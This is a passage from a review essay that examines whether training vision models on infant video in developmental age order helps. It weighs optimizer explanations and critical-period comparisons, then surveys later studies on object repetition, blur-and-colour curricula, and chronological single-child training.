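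VideoMAE is a transformer, and plain gradient descent is known to work poorly on transformers. In *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization*, Tomihari and Sato (2025) attribute part of the problem to gradients that differ so much in size between parts of the network that no single step size suits them all. They analyze models that already have some training. In experiments in *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026), plain gradient descent could match Adam on convolutional networks but not on transformers. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) emphasizes batch size more than network structure, and reports that early progress under plain gradient descent depends mainly on the number of steps. Under either explanation, a transformer trained with plain gradient descent for only 5,000 steps per stage would be expected to learn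 poorly.

A mismatch between optimizer and architecture can't fully explain the advantage of developmental order. SimCLR-TT used a convolutional network, which plain gradient descent usually trains well, and developmental order still did better, though by a smaller margin. However, SimCLR-TT had only 1,500 steps per stage and may not have trained for long enough.

More training also narrowed the gap. The reverse-order model approached the developmental model's score when the team gave it many more steps on the youngest infants' video at the end. Results elsewhere are often similar. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports that language models trained on easy text first usually beat models trained on shuffled text for roughly the first four billion tokens (word pieces), and then the lead narrowed. According to *The Order Is The Message* (2026), Wu and colleagues ran thousands of ordering experiments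 and found only marginal benefits on clean data once training had converged.

The order of training data can matter even when the total amount of each kind is the same. In *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026), an easy-to-hard order improved performance on hard examples more than a fixed mixture with the same total exposure did, and a hard-to-easy order was often harmful. Nobody has shown this effect for infant video over long training.

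Poorly chosen settings can also make a curriculum look useful. In *Curriculum Learning with Adam*, Weber, Jumelet and colleagues (2023) reproduced a method in which a second network learns how much weight to give each training example. The method sped up learning at low learning rates but stopped helping once they tuned the settings. Giving every example in a batch the same average weight worked just as well. The benefit came from the changing weights, which made the Adam optimizer take larger steps, and not from which examples came first.

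The infant experiment used a different optimizer, so this exact fault cannot explain it. But the team varied only the optimizer, frame rate and stage length in its robustness tests, not the learning rate. With plain gradient descent, raising the learning rate lengthens each step just as a larger gradient does. A reverse-order run with a higher learning rate would be an easy and informative check.

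Sheybani and colleagues suggest in reply that the older infants' video produces a more rugged loss landscape, meaning that the loss rises and falls unevenly as the parameters change, and that Adam and AdamW are designed to handle this. They add that the extra mechanisms in these optimizers may or may not bring them closer to human visual learning. The first point describes how a weak optimizer could get stuck, so it explains the AdamW result but doesn't support the claim that order is important. The second point is fair, but it applies equally to plain gradient descent.

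The youngest infants' video may help because early experience limits what a network can learn later, or only because easy data gets a weak optimizer started. In the first case, the reverse-order model should stay behind however long it trains, while in the second it should catch up with more training or a better optimizer. Most of the evidence favours the second explanation, though the AdamW result comes from a single reported task. That explanation is a weaker claim, but a faster start could still matter to a baby, who needs to see a cup before reaching for it.

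### The comparison with critical periods

Sheybani and colleagues note that the first few months of life are a critical period for human vision, and that researchers usually attribute such periods to changes in the brain. They think their results suggest that the properties of the earliest experiences "in and of themselves constrain what can be learned" later.

*A Sensitive Period for Automaticity Rather than Ability* defines a sensitive period as a time when experience has particularly strong effects, and after which restoring normal input does not fully undo the effects of abnormal input. The infant-video experiment meets the first condition, since the first stage of training mattered most. It doesn't clearly meet the second, because later training on the youngest infants' video closed most of the gap.

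Children born with cataracts follow a very different course from the models. Maurer (2017), in *Critical periods re-examined*, reports that babies treated for cataracts in both eyes began to see finer detail within an hour of their first clear sight, and almost all had normal acuity for their age by their first birthday. Their acuity stopped improving at about two, whereas other children's improved roughly fourfold between the ages of two and seven. Even two months without patterned vision left a seemingly permanent deficit. Maurer calls this a sleeper effect because the damage appears long after its cause. In the models, the gap was already present after the first stage and smallest at the end of training.

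The missing experience also differs, because a dense cataract blocks all patterned vision, while the reverse-order model received clear video from the start, beginning with the older babies' views. No child has grown up with the views in that order. A closer comparison might be children whose cataracts developed after birth, since they had normal input first. Maurer found that their perception of overall motion was normal in adulthood, even when the cataracts had begun before the first birthday. People born with cataracts in both eyes needed at least 40% of the dots in a display to move together before they could see the direction, compared with 8% for people with normal sight. These results support the special importance of the first months, but they concern having patterned vision at all, so they are weak evidence about slow or simple views.

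The brain's own development is also still a strong candidate explanation. In *Altered visual cortex excitatory/inhibitory ratio following transient congenital visual deprivation in humans*, Pant, Pitchaimuthu and colleagues (2025) review animal research that links the end of sensitive periods to the maturing of inhibitory circuits, which restrain the activity of other neurons. They also scanned ten people who were born with cataracts and gained sight after an average of 12 years. Years after surgery, these people had a lower ratio of excitatory to inhibitory chemicals in their visual cortex than sighted people did. But early visual experience also helps tune inhibitory circuits, at least in animals, so the effects of experience and brain development are hard to separate.

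Artificial neural networks can show something like a biological critical period. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained networks on blurred photographs, then gave them 160 full passes through the sharp originals, as many as a network that had never seen the blur. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the networks still made more errors after the sharp training, up to three times as many. Starting with upside-down pictures did no lasting harm. The effect of blur also appeared with Adam, so a weak optimizer does not explain it. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found similar periods in much simpler networks and attributes them to depth and the structure of the data.

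These results make the claim of Sheybani and colleagues more plausible in principle, but the damage may be partly reversible. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment and found that resetting the learning rate to its starting value almost closed the gap. The blur result also counts against the idea that simple input is always a good start, since blurring simplifies a picture.

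Achille and colleagues gave both networks the same long period of normal training before comparing them. The equivalent for infant video would be to train the finished developmental-order and reverse-order models on the same age-mixed footage until neither improved, then see whether a gap remained.

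## Later studies of repetition, early simplicity and natural order

Sheybani and colleagues suggested that the youngest infants' video helps partly because it shows the same things many times. Smith's later work measures that kind of repetition, but in older babies. Other groups have trained models on images that imitate a baby's poor eyesight, or on one child's recordings in the order the child lived them. Most of these experiments change something other than age order. The one that directly compared age order with ordinary training found that they did about equally well.

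### Many views of the same few objects

In a diary study published in 1987, the psychologist Carolyn Mervis tracked the objects her one-year-old son saw and the names he heard. His experience of ducks came mostly from a lifelike toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. Mervis worried that he could not form a general idea of ducks from so few examples. Yet when babies aged six to twelve months hear a familiar name, they tend to look at a picture of the right kind of object, even if they have never seen that particular one.

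Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, examined whether other infants' experience is as narrow. They took head-camera recordings of 87 mealtimes from 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months and sampled one image every five seconds. Coders identified each individual bottle, bowl, cup, spoon, chair, table, door and window. On average, the most common object in a category made up 48% of an infant's views of that category, from 29% for chairs to 75% for tables. The three most common objects together made up 78%.

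Across these repeated views, the same cup may be upright, upside down, half hidden or tinted by a nearby screen. The team compared the colours of every pair of images that showed the same category to the same infant. Many pairs showing the infant's most common object were near-matches, but in many others the two images looked very different.

To study the overall pattern, the team drew a network for each infant and category. Each image was a point, and a line joined two images if their similarity was in the top 10%. The networks had dense clusters of similar images with sparser links between the clusters, a pattern the team calls "lumpy". In these networks, 20% of images had no links, compared with 26% to 50% in three kinds of randomised network.

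Two of the three randomised versions moved images between infants as well as between categories. Some of the extra links in the real networks may therefore exist only because each infant's images come from a single home. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the effects of the objects and the background.

They then built small labelled training sets with and without this kind of repetition. From ShapeNet, a collection of 3D object models, they made 3,600 training images covering six categories, with six objects in each. In the uniform set, each object supplied about a sixth of its category's images. In the lumpy set, one object supplied 35%. From PetFace, a collection of photographs of individual animals' faces, they made a uniform set with one picture each of 250 animals per species, and a lumpy set with about 190 animals per species and extra pictures of one of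 them.

The team trained three kinds of network from scratch and tested them on objects and animals that were not in the training sets. Every kind of network did better with the lumpy sets, on both collections. The average advantage was 3.83, presumably in percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 4.8). The team calls this small, but it is still surprising, because more variety usually helps a network generalise and the PetFace networks did better with fewer animals.

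It is less clear that lumpiness caused the improvement. Some of the extra PetFace pictures were mirror images, and adding mirrored copies is a standard way to improve generalisation. By the team's measures, the lumpy PetFace set was clearly lumpier than the uniform one on only one of four types of image feature. The repetition may have helped for some other reason, as the team acknowledges.

The experiment varied what was in the training set but did not vary the order in which the networks saw it. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that a learner might benefit from seeing a few familiar objects first and more variety later, but they did not test this. The infants in their study were also well past two to four months, the age range that mattered most in the 2023 experiment.

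### Recognising objects by their outlines

Smith, Sheybani and Tiganj compared toddlers with vision models in ModelVsBaby, a 2024 preprint. Indiana University describes the task on its *Learning from infant perspective* page, whose title seems to have been swapped with that of the ModelVsBaby page. A child hears the name of an object and picks the matching picture from a small array. The pictures cover eight familiar categories and come in five types: realistic pictures, silhouettes, blurred pictures, isolated patches of detail, and versions built from geons (simple solid shapes such as blocks and cylinders).

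Children recognised silhouettes about as well as realistic pictures, and did worse on the other three types. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, but their scores also depended heavily on the type of image.

Babies may use outlines much earlier than this. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* cites an experiment in which three- and four-month-olds distinguished cats from dogs by their silhouettes alone. It also cites a finding that removing fine detail from the same pictures helped a neural network tell the animals apart.

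ModelVsBaby compares learners after training, so it does not test the effect of training order. But researchers could use it to test the developmental and reverse-order models, which would show whether age order changes which visual cues a model relies on, as well as its accuracy.

### Starting with blurred and grey images

Babies' vision starts out blurry and weak in colour and improves over the first year. The 2023 experiment left out this improvement. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, a paper for the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) imitated it by degrading the training images and then gradually restoring them.

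Their method, CATDiet, brings in colour over five stages. Each training image is a blend:

$$sI_c + (1-s)I_g$$

Here $I_c$ is the colour version of the image, $I_g$ is the grey version, and $s$ is the share of colour, which rises from between 0.20 and 0.36 in the first stage to between 0.84 and 1 in the last. A blur filter also weakens in five steps until it has no effect. Throughout, the model learns to give neighbouring video frames similar representations, much as SimCLR-TT does. A longer version, CombDiet, uses CATDiet for the first 30% of training, then switches to standard image alterations while still matching neighbouring frames.

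The team first compared training orders on videos that circle around everyday objects. They tested the models on corrupted images, such as noisy or foggy ones, using an error score for which lower is better. With the colour schedule alone, the model trained from grey to colour scored 84.8%, the one trained on mixed stages scored 87.3%, and the one trained from colour to grey scored 94.1%. However, the last model finished its training on mostly grey images and was then tested in colour, so part of its poor score may come from ending on grey rather than from starting in colour.

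CombDiet largely avoids this problem, because the version with shuffled early stages also spends the last 70% of training on standard images. Cai and colleagues ran this comparison on about 35,000 frames of SAYCam video from one child. They paired two network types with two training methods, SimCLR and DINO. DINO trains a network to match a slowly updated copy of itself. The table shows the percentage of objects each model recognised in the child's video and in 15 categories from ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

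| Method and network | Child's video: CombDiet | Shuffled stages | Standard training | ImageNet: CombDiet | Shuffled stages | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, transformer | 54.5 | 50.0 | 48.8 | 63.7 | 62.0 | 63.2 |
| SimCLR, convolutional | 63.0 | 56.3 | 54.9 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 75.2 |
| DINO, transformer | 55.1 | 52.4 | 54.6 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 68.0 |
| DINO, convolutional | 59.9 | 43.5 | 52.6 | 75.9 | 65.6 | 74.9 |

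On the child's video, CombDiet beat the shuffled version by 2.7 to 16.4 points. On ImageNet, it beat the shuffled version in all four cases but was within two points of standard training, ahead in two cases and behind in two. Training with shuffled blur and greyness did worse than standard training in all four. For ordinary photographs, then, the right order seems mainly to keep degraded images from doing harm.

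The gains were clearer in judging which of two objects was nearer, where CombDiet scored about three to eight points above both alternatives. Results were mixed for silhouettes, which toddlers recognise well. With DINO and a transformer, CombDiet scored 62.2% against 51.1% for standard training, but with SimCLR and a convolutional network it scored 41.1% against 54.4%.

Cai and colleagues used AdamW, which produced comparable scores for developmental and reverse order in the 2023 follow-up. Order can therefore matter even when the optimizer is not weak, at least when the stages differ as much as blurred grey images and sharp colour ones.

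The paper also reports something like a sensitive period. With CATDiet, the network's Fisher information, a measure of how strongly small changes to its parameters affect its output, rose until around the fifth pass through the data and then fell, whereas with shuffled stages it only fell. The paper compares this to the rise and fall in the density of connections between neurons in the macaque visual cortex.

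But the colour and blur schedules both keep their first stage for ten passes, so the peak came before the images began to improve. The peak seems to result from starting with degraded images rather than from the sequence that follows. The short duration may also explain why early blur did not cause the lasting damage that Achille and colleagues found.

CATDiet did not vary the infant's age. The amount of blur depended on how far training had progressed, regardless of the child's age in the frame. CATDiet imitates changes in the visual system, not the changes in posture and movement behind Smith's curriculum. A fuller test could combine the two, starting with heavily blurred video from two-month-olds and moving on to sharper video from older infants.

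### One child's video in order

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing age order in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. They used a release of BabyView with 868 hours of video from 34 children. Their model receives one complete frame and 10% of a second frame, recorded 150 to 450 milliseconds later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what the scene looks like, so the visible parts of the second mainly add information about movement.

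"Zero-shot" means the researchers test the model without training a classifier on top of it. They alter its input slightly and measure how its prediction changes. To track a point, they add a white dot to the first frame and find where the dot appears in the predicted second frame. To pick out an object, they shift one small patch of it and see which other pixels move too. They also judge depth by tracking points between the views of two side-by-side cameras, since nearer points shift more. A model trained on all of BabyView correctly judged which of two points was farther away 94.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

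The team then trained models on 132 hours of video from a single child, recorded when the child was between 9 and 30 months old. It trained some of these models on the video once, in order of the child's age, shuffling ten-second clips only within windows of five minutes, thirty minutes or one day. The age-ordered models performed about as well on every test as a model trained on the same child's video in the ordinary way.

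Age order brought no clear benefit in this experiment. It also did no clear harm, although networks that learn from a changing stream often forget what they learned earlier. The result fits the 2023 follow-up test, which used AdamW, as Aw and colleagues did. It does not contradict the main 2023 result, because the video starts at nine months and so lacks the early views that gave models a quick start. The team also does not report a reverse-order run.

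The training task mattered much more than the order. When the team hid 90% of both frames, which is closer to how VideoMAE normally trains, accuracy on the depth test fell from 94.2% to 71.8%. The 2023 ordering effect may also depend on VideoMAE's training task.

Abilities also emerged at different times in the model trained on all the children, even though its data did not follow age order. The model reached 80% of its eventual gain in depth judgement after 4.6% of training, but took 69.8% of training to reach the same point in picking out objects. Aw and colleagues caution that the difference partly reflects how hard each test is.

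In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how a model could learn words from one child's experience, using 221 hours of SAYCam video with 37,486 transcribed utterances. Earlier word-learning models had gone through such data in shuffled order as many as 400 times, which no child does. Their model, BabyCL, goes through the data once in chronological order.

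BabyCL doesn't discard each moment after seeing it, however. It divides the video into events of about three minutes and keeps two stores of past material, one for video and one for utterances paired with frames. Each store has a recent part that can hold 10% of the stream and a long-term part that can hold 50%. Training batches mix material from both parts, a technique called replay. The model minimises a combined loss:

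$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5(\mathcal{L}_I + \mathcal{L}_S) + 0.5\mathcal{L}_C$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_I$, is SimCLR's loss for single frames. The second, $\mathcal{L}_S$, rewards the model for identifying which event a frame came from, and $\mathcal{L}_C$ rewards it for matching frames to the words spoken at the time.

In the main test, each model had to choose which of four images matched a word, so guessing would give 25%. BabyCL scored 43.4%. A naive streaming model scored 27.5%, and a simpler model with a matched amount of replay scored 36.4%. A model trained on shuffled data for 400 passes scored 57.3%.

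BabyCL scored about 14 points lower than the model trained on shuffled data, but the gap can't be attributed to chronological order alone, because the shuffled model also made far more passes through the data. One model may also have started with pretraining that the other lacked. The paper describes training from scratch, but an appendix lists pretrained vision networks among its materials without specifying which models used them. A cleaner test of chronological order would run BabyCL's whole procedure on the same recordings with the months reversed or shuffled.

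BabyCL also needs a large memory. When the team cut the video store to 2% of the stream for recent material and 10% for older material, BabyCL's score fell from 45.0% to 38.5%. It lost most of its advantage over the simpler replay model, which scored 37.5% in the same comparison of selected runs.

### Chronological order and age order

Chronological order within one child's recordings differs from Smith's age-based stages. Smith's claim is about changes over months, while BabyCL's design mainly addresses short-term repetition, such as an afternoon spent in one room. Such repetition can make a network overfit to recent frames and forget earlier ones.

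Replay also weakens the age order. Three quarters of the material BabyCL draws from each store comes from the long-term part, which keeps a random sample of everything so far. By the time the child is two, most of each batch was recorded when the child was younger. SAYCam also starts at six months, so even a strictly chronological pass begins at the age of the middle group in the 2023 experiment.

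Ramirez and colleagues suggest that repetition of familiar objects matters. If so, pooling videos from different children, as the 2023 experiment did, could remove part of what makes the natural sequence useful, because the same cup and table no longer appear month after month.

Of these later studies, only Aw and colleagues' varies age order itself, and its video comes from a single child and starts at nine months. Jiang and colleagues train in age order, but the training they compare this with also differs in the number of passes through the data. Cai and colleagues vary the order of simulated changes in eyesight, Ramirez and colleagues vary how often the same object appears, and ModelVsBaby varies the type of test image. None repeats the 2023 comparison using video from two- to four-month-olds.
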